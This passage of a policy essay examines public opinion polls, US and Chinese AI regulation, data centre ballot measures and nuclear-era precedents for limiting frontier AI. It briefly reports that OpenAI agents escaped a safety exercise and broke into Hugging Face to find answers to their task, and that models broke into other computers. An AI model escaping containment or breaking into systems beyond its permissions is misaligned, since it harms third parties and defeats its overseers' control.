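Abstention could also help by keeping another competitor out of the race. This matters very little for a model like Apertus, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to speed up to stay ahead of it. But a $500 billion project would give American and Chinese developers a new rival, which would be under pressure to cut corners to catch up. Forethought lists extreme competition among the dangers of stronger middle powers. Leicht criticises safety advocates for letting this worry make them hesitant to support European computing and frontier models. The worry seems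 reasonable for a project on the scale he describes, but excessive for the smaller ones European governments are funding now.

### When abstention only adds dependence

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Hospitals, banks and ministries in allied countries can lose a service this way without having done anything wrong. Brookings describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management". On this view, a middle power that abstains still faces cyberattacks, job losses and accidents from other countries' models, but has less say over them and gets a smaller share of the profits.

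Leicht agrees that only a frontier model of their own would guarantee middle powers access. But most projects that governments call sovereign would not provide that guarantee. Noetra depends on American chips, and Apertus cannot replace the best American models for difficult work. A country that cancelled a modest national model would therefore lose some skills and a fallback for simple tasks, but it would hardly be more dependent on foreign frontier models than before. Free Chinese models would remain available, though they carry their own security risks.

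A government could also renounce frontier training and still reduce its dependence. It could employ people who can test foreign models, buy from several suppliers, keep enough computers in the country to run downloaded models in an emergency, and support the industries that AI developers rely on. Britain and Canada already do some of this. Such a policy would be more useful than a symbolic national chatbot or a declaration of principle.

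Middle powers might promise not to develop frontier AI in exchange for guaranteed access to other countries' models, much as Sweden obtained American reactor fuel and missiles in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. The United States took the possibility of a Swedish bomb seriously, but it would have little reason to make such a deal over AI unless it thought the middle powers could otherwise develop frontier models themselves. At present, only a large coalition could convince it of that.

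## What do people want their governments to do about advanced AI?

In several American polls, about two-thirds of respondents have backed a pause or a ban on advanced AI. Most people also back safety rules that would let companies keep developing AI, and when pollsters make them choose between rules and a ban, they choose the rules.

### Most Americans think AI is moving too fast

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the "too quickly" share at 63 per cent in February. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16 per cent chose, while AP-NORC's three answers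 about speed accounted for 99 per cent of its respondents. It seems that, without the "not sure" option, most of those who chose it would have called the pace about right or too slow.

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but polls differ on the size of the gap between them. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held this view. A few months earlier, YouGov had found 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans did.

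AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave the same weight to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

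Respondents rated each of these goals separately, so they did not have to choose between them. A Fox News poll in December 2025 came closer to testing the argument about China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Rivalry with China therefore doesn't seem to make most Americans want to hurry. But the poll did not require voters who chose the careful approach to accept that China would take the lead.

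### Polls on a pause or a ban

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a poll of 1,509 American adults from the summer of 2025. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Sixty-seven per cent were in favour, 16 per cent were against and 17 per cent were unsure. The wording probably raised support, because it credited the idea to experts and presented the pause as temporary. It also left out whether other countries would pause. A voluntary national limit is harder to support, since it may mean stopping while a rival continues.

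The Future of Life Institute commissioned a longer survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or opposed it altogether. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives the full results, shows that 30 per cent would never allow it, so about 34 per cent would accept it after proof of safety.

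Respondents could support any number of approaches to advanced AI. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. At least 37 per cent therefore supported both (73 + 64 − 100), although a country cannot pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution.

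Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, and added that many researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Respondents who had never considered the question would have formed an opinion partly from this text.

Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that ran the survey, also tested what people knew about current AI. Among those with high scores, 79 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. The test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly measured awareness of the dangers, and the gap may not mean that people worry more as they learn more. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or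 expert were unusually friendly to the industry, and 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted development.

Two polls from September 2026 found similar majorities, though neither offered respondents an alternative. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent supported the bill, including 63 per cent of Republicans, and 25 per cent opposed it. In a separate Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters, 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Opposing this is not the same as wanting the government to forbid it. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, adds that 61 per cent expected humans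 to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI.

### Voters prefer standards to a ban

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling organisation, offered 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
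| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would stop companies from building anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe. The mandatory standards would require companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control. With no regulation, users alone would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

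Support for the ban fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory standards rather than no regulation. These answers are consistent, because most voters ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. In a poll that covers only a ban, the second choice of many voters looks like their first. Support for a ban on local data centres similarly fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the institute included safeguards in the alternative.

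A politician under pressure to ban more powerful AI could satisfy most of the ban's supporters with standards like those in the EU's AI Act, which may do little to slow development.

Yet in the same survey 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That is close to the ban that only 21 per cent chose over standards. The 82 per cent were responding to a single statement rather than choosing between policies, and "smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than today's". People also tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. But the two answers may be more consistent than they seem. If a regulator took the standards literally and required proof that a model could not evade human control, a developer without that proof would have to stop. The survey doesn't show whether voters want this or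 imagine a safety inspection that most companies pass.

The 8 per cent figure for no regulation also understates opposition to strict rules, because most people who oppose strict rules still want some regulation. When the institute offered a "light touch" as the alternative to a formal review like the one for new drugs, 20 per cent chose the light touch. In August 2026 Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 25 per cent favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation and 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of the risks.

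Other pollsters have also found that people want AI development to be cautious but not halted. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent wanted companies to take their time and avoid errors, accepting that breakthroughs might come later, while 23 per cent preferred speed, even with mistakes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

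### Who pays for the polls

Several of these figures come from organisations that want a particular answer, including the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute. The latter's *New Polling* describes the institute's purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. The institute also has a sister organisation that lobbies. Its finding that voters prefer standards to a ban suits its case for oversight, though it is inconvenient for campaigners who want a ban.

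In a poll sponsored by Google, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 21 countries whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to protect affected industries through regulation. Innovation won by 58 to 41 per cent overall, and by 53 to 44 in the United States, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. The question offered protecting industries as the only reason to regulate. Most people in the American polls gave safety as their reason for wanting rules, so the Ipsos results don't contradict those polls.

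The sponsor seems to influence results more through its choice of questions than its choice of respondents. The AI Policy Institute recruits from online panels that people join voluntarily, while Pew and AP-NORC draw random samples. But in June 2026, 56 per cent of the voters the institute surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 per cent of adults in Pew Research Center (2026). In 2023 the institute had another pollster repeat some of its questions, and the results closely matched.

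Survey results for smaller groups are less reliable. In the institute's survey, concern rose with age, from 41 per cent among voters under 35 to 73 per cent among those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found the opposite on a different question, with people under 30 more worried than people over 60. Gallup also reports that young adults are becoming more sceptical of AI. This evidence is too weak to support a claim that one generation will demand limits.

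### Europeans want careful management and control of their own infrastructure

The broadest European survey, reported in *Preliminary Survey Results*, is now quite old. In January and February 2023, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues asked 9,350 people in ten European countries and 4,000 Americans whether AI "requires careful management". Ninety-two per cent of Europeans and 91 per cent of Americans agreed. The researchers admit that a statement like this invites agreement. Almost anyone could accept it, including an executive who believes their company already manages AI carefully.

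The change over time is more informative because the question's wording stayed nearly the same. The share of Europeans who totally agreed rose from 53 per cent in 2017 to 68 per cent in 2023, although the earlier question covered robots as well as AI. Among Americans, the share rose from 52 per cent in 2018 to 71 per cent.

Polls outside the United States have seldom asked about stopping development. One exception is a British poll of about 2,300 adults in January 2025, commissioned by ControlAI, which wants a treaty against superintelligence. Sixty per cent favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, while 87 per cent wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. British opinion resembles American opinion, with majorities for both policies and a larger one for safety rules. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, so the poll does not show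 how many would give up the ban if they got the law.

Europeans also want more control over their digital infrastructure, which could lead their governments to build more. In the EU's 2026 Digital Decade survey, 85 per cent wanted such infrastructure under European control. This can mean cables, data centres and cloud services, and a person can want Europe to control these without wanting a European rival to OpenAI. But the European Commission can cite this public support when arguing for its gigafactories.

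Caution and control would conflict if a European company wanted to train a model that the Commission considered dangerous. Many Europeans want both, since majorities of 92 and 85 per cent must largely overlap if opinion has not changed much between the surveys. No result so far shows which they would put first.

In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, described by Stanford HAI, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Within the EU, Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting and Greeks and Italians among the least.

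### More optimism in Asia

Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Fifty-nine per cent thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, but 52 per cent said these products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were mostly less excited and more nervous.

The countries also differ in how far people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly.

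| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Switzerland | 55% |
| Average of all countries | 54% |
| Sweden | 46% |
| South Korea | 46% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

An optimistic public is unlikely to demand a limit on frontier AI, but high trust in its government might make it more willing to accept one. In Singapore, restraint would therefore probably have to begin with officials. The United States has the opposite difficulty, because many people want rules but don't expect their government to write good ones. These answers also depend on the wording of the question. When Pew asked Americans in the same year whether they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44 per cent said they did.

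Opinion varies widely across Asia. In the Google and Ipsos survey, 70 per cent of South Koreans put innovation ahead of regulation, compared with only 46 per cent of Indians. Nervousness about AI also rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, richer and more urban people, who may have more to gain from AI than others in their country. People in China may also be less willing to criticise a technology that the state promotes.

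### How much do voters care?

The polls show which side people take much more clearly than how much the issue matters to them. Mousicos suggested before the American elections of November 2026 that fears about AI could influence who controlled Congress. But a voter may oppose superintelligence and still choose a candidate because of prices, health care or immigration. None of the results above ranks AI against such issues, so they cannot show how many votes a party would lose by ignoring it.

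Indirect evidence suggests that the salience of AI is growing from a low level. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, though people can expect this without planning to change their own vote. Anger may be a better sign of who will act. Rutgers researchers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Even in Verasight's poll, 36 per cent strongly favoured a pause, about half of all those who supported one.

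Voters who do care have no obvious party to support. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent thought neither party would do a good job. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI. Party leaders have little to fear from voters who see no better alternative, although the first party to win these voters' trust could gain a good deal.

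Many people also expect advanced AI to arrive whether or not they want it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67 per cent thought that superhuman AI would be developed, while 23 per cent thought that something would prevent it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who feels this way has little reason to vote on the issue.

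General attitudes to AI have been fairly stable. Pew found that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about it in June 2025 and 52 per cent a year later, a period in which AI improved a great deal. The changes other pollsters have found are mostly towards more negative views. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI more and liking it less, and Gallup found that trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent in a year.

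Opinions about particular policies are less settled. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, 41 per cent feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27 per cent that it would go too far, but about a third were not sure. Bryson Gillette calls public knowledge of AI "broad, but not deep", and found that 44 per cent of adults had never or hardly ever used it. Such opinions could shift either way after an accident, a wave of layoffs or a determined campaign, as Swedish opinion on nuclear weapons did after 1957.

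The worry most likely to affect people's votes may be about jobs rather than superintelligence. Seven in ten Americans in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and respondents to the AP-NORC poll cared as much about protecting workers as about human control. A government could respond to that worry with retraining, unemployment benefits or rules on layoffs, without restricting the training of frontier models.

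## Has public concern produced limits in the United States and China?

Limits on training in the United States and China would bind the companies at the frontier and their closest competitors, respectively. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is the only other country with much frontier research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

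### State laws and the fight to override them

American worries about AI have had their clearest effect on state law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety plan before training their largest models and to keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. These laws make risky behaviour harder to hide, but they do not limit which models companies can train.

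Many Republicans in Congress want federal law to override, or pre-empt, even these rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass a freeze, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In a YouGov poll that month, 57 per cent opposed putting pre-emption into the annual defence bill and 19 per cent supported it. Even Trump voters opposed it, by 43 to 25 per cent. The figures come from *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a collection by Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation. Congress passed the defence bill without pre-emption.

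In 2026 the White House published a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Some members of Congress offered safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

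A Senate draft in September would go further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block a model's release would leave training legal, but it might discourage training because investors would be reluctant to spend billions on a model that the government could keep off the market.

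Neither draft had become law by early December. Public opposition to pre-emption probably helped save the state laws, although governors defending their own powers and parents worried about chatbots mattered too. The easiest route to a limit on training is for a single state, such as California, to impose one on the companies based there. A federal law that suspended state rules on development would remove that option.

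### Campaign money and the midterms

The AI industry entered the 2026 elections with a great deal of money, mostly in super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards, but neither group was set up to stop AI development.

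The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $21.3 million on the race, about two-fifths of their primary spending. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters opposed regulation.

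The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI that might take their jobs. But spending on safe seats is a cheap way to win the goodwill of people who are certain to be in Congress, so the figure doesn't prove that the industry was frightened.

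In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom either network supported also lost. But *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) points out that Republicans did badly across the country that night and that AI was rarely the main issue. The elections showed that AI money can't reliably defeat a candidate, but not that voters would punish a party for refusing to limit frontier AI.

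Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

One bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would limit AI development directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026. They cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assigned task.

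Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar compare the maximum prison sentence of 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

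The definition of superintelligence is the bill's weakest part. It sets a much lower standard than the usual definition, covering any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The best current models already match skilled people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and writing, so a court might find them illegal. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The sponsors could fix this by narrowing the definition, but they would then have to specify a capability that inspectors could test for before a model had it.

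The bill has not become law and has little chance of passing in its present form. When Sanders announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its support was unclear, though Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon were already allies against data centres. Most voters support a pause and ban like the bill's, but they prefer safety standards when pollsters offer both, so a member of Congress who votes for audits can expect to satisfy most of them. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would be easier to defend in court and would not affect existing products, but companies already use AI in so much of their research that it would be hard to define which uses to ban.

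### What the companies promised the White House

The Trump administration chose voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord covers frontier models generally.

Under the accord, companies monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into other people's computers, which models from three signatories had recently done. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, according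 to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and to aim for a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who thought a training run was dangerous could tell the board but would have no power to stop the run.

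The US government's reviews of frontier models are voluntary and partly secret. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework for them, and in September a group of campaigners wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Voters can't easily demand that officials enforce a framework that the public hasn't seen.

Public concern may have encouraged the accord, since Trump signed it five weeks before the midterms. But the break-ins had just embarrassed the companies, and several of their leaders had called for slower progress that month. Those events are enough to explain an agreement that required so little of its signatories. There is evidence that ministers or party leaders in 1950s Sweden changed course because they feared losing votes, but there is no such evidence in this case.

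### Towns that refuse data centres

Local opposition to data centres could physically limit AI, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and a great deal of electricity. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that, of 1,330 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026, 49 per cent opposed building new data centres in their area, 21 per cent supported it and 30 per cent were neutral. Thirty-one per cent were strongly opposed. Some opponents may still accept data centres elsewhere, since the question covered only their own area.

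On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry won only one, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and that voters in five other Ohio communities banned all data centres. Some communities in Illinois supported a moratorium on large data centres. An October poll found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones.

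*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won the Texas governorship after calling on her Republican predecessor to impose a data center moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Texas has so much land and electricity that a moratorium there would matter far more than one in Conneaut. Her first months in office will show whether she still wants one.

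The bans have probably done little to slow frontier training so far. They don't close Ohio's more than 200 existing data centres, and a company can build in the next county, another state or another country. Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, is designed for about a gigawatt, 40 times the limit in Conneaut. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that protesters had helped to block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. But delayed projects may still go ahead, and the dollar total is a poor measure of lost computing power. If chips became scarce, a company could serve fewer customers before it cut back on training.

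Most opponents of data centres are trying to prevent local harms rather than dangerous AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among their concerns, and Trapnell adds water and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes how Black environmental organisers had fought over pollution for years before the vote. Ruddock spoke to an organiser in Texas who contrasted school closures with the billions in public money going to data centres. A company can answer such complaints by paying for its own power station, using quieter cooling or giving up a tax break, and still build the data centre.

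Sanders has tried to connect local anger about data centres with the larger danger from AI. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) concerns experts' warnings of catastrophe and does not mention electricity bills. People can block something together for different reasons. The Swedish air force and the Swedish peace movement ended up on the same side, the first because it wanted new fighters and the second because it wanted disarmament. But a national moratorium would need a majority in Congress, and its supporters there would have to stay united after the industry had offered cheaper electricity to some of them.

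### The fear of losing to China

The main argument against an American limit is that it would give China the lead. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and that winning the race meant removing bureaucratic hurdles, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. The estimate by Scher and colleagues supports part of this argument. If Chinese developers are six months behind, a two-year American pause would leave them well ahead, and the world would still get the more dangerous models.

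The argument is much weaker against limits that cause delays of less than six months. An audit or safety test that delays a model by three weeks doesn't eliminate the lead. Chinese companies also learn from American models and published research, so a pause would probably slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. Scher and colleagues conclude that the two governments should stop together. Under their proposal, a coalition led by both countries would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and would track AI chips to detect violations. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. The Ban Act would make such an agreement American policy, but would start the American ban without waiting for it.

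Voters seem less worried about the AI race than politicians are. In a July 2024 poll in Public Citizen's collection, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be first. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal few people would oppose. In Congress, by contrast, competition with China was producing an unusually broad consensus on AI, according to a Newsweek story summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026).

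American identity adds to the difficulty. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke about American leadership in AI and rejected global governance of the technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Leaders who see their country this way will feel that a pause gives up its rightful place, as well as some income and security. Hymans found that the leaders most determined to build the bomb combined fear of a rival with national pride. Sweden could give up nuclear weapons without losing a position it already held. An American president who wanted a limit would probably have to present it as leadership, much as earlier presidents did with the NPT, and would find it easier if China accepted the same limit.

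No American law in force in early December 2026 stops a company from training a more capable model. The strongest federal intervention, the June order that kept foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, restricted access rather than training and didn't last. Anthropic later decided on its own to delay its next training run. Public concern has influenced policy by helping to defend state reporting rules and keep data centres out of some towns, but it has not yet limited frontier AI.

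### How concern reaches China's leaders

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, and no independent group can campaign against the AI industry as Swedish activists campaigned against the bomb. Public anger can still change policy. In 2020 millions of people read an article in the magazine Renwu about how delivery apps' algorithms pushed couriers to ride dangerously fast. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest. In July 2013 the city of Jiangmen cancelled a planned uranium-processing plant a day after hundreds of residents marched against it.

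In both cases people could see the harm, and the government could satisfy them without giving up anything essential. Platforms still use algorithms to manage couriers, and the state could process uranium elsewhere. Frontier AI is a national priority, so a protest against training it would meet much more resistance, and its organisers would face greater personal risk.

China's leaders hear worries about losing control of AI mostly from experts. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's most decorated computer scientist, and other senior Chinese researchers met foreign colleagues in Beijing and called for red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. The timing is consistent with the experts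 having influenced him, but the discussions that would show whether they did are secret.

Officials also read party journals to gauge which ideas have become acceptable. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese officials can now raise the subject with less fear of seeming alarmist. But the essay was about global governance, so it may have been meant partly for foreign governments, and it placed no restrictions on Chinese laboratories.

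### What Chinese law covers

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow the state's restrictions on political content, and many must first pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally, as it probably can in Europe. The rules reflect the Communist Party's wish to control information more than fear of losing control of a model.

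A broader law may follow. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. If "whole life cycle" includes training, this would be the first Chinese rule to cover it, but the phrase could mean only record-keeping and tests. The government has promised an AI law before. One was on the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not on the plan for 2025. China has also joined the other G20 members in endorsing an American-backed framework of light regulation. The framework is not binding, but China's endorsement gives little reason to expect that it will soon restrain its own developers.

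It is difficult to know what the Chinese public wants. Some of the enthusiasm for AI that Chinese respondents express in international surveys is probably real, since people may associate new technology with three decades of rising incomes. But the survey questions are mainly about products, so even frank answers wouldn't show whether people would support a ban on superintelligence if someone were free to propose one. The lack of protest is also weak evidence, because people may keep quiet out of contentment, caution or lack of information.

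No known Chinese rule limits how capable a model a company may train. If the promised law includes one, it will most likely come from the experts and officials who have warned about losing control of AI. If China's leaders accepted their advice, they could impose a limit much faster than Congress could, and could lift it without explaining why.

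## What can scientists, AI workers and campaigners achieve?

Governments and companies need scientists to build a dangerous technology, so scientists can influence it in ways that other campaigners cannot. They can withhold results, refuse to do the work, or explain the dangers to leaders who would not otherwise understand them. Physicists tried all of this with the atomic bomb. They mostly failed before 1945 but had rather more success during the Cold War.

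### Szilard's attempts to control the bomb

In the 1930s, Leo Szilard foresaw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934. Katja Grace studied his response for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Grace could not establish whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither.

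Szilard had more success in persuading other physicists not to publish sensitive results. This effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Its publication led several governments to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme, though it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Hatz reports that, overall, she judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. A voluntary pause among AI companies would be vulnerable to a single refusal, as the scientists' international secrecy agreement was.

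In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible, and Roosevelt's government set up an advisory committee on uranium. This was Szilard's best-known success, and it was a step towards building the bomb. It may have made little difference, because Grace finds no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

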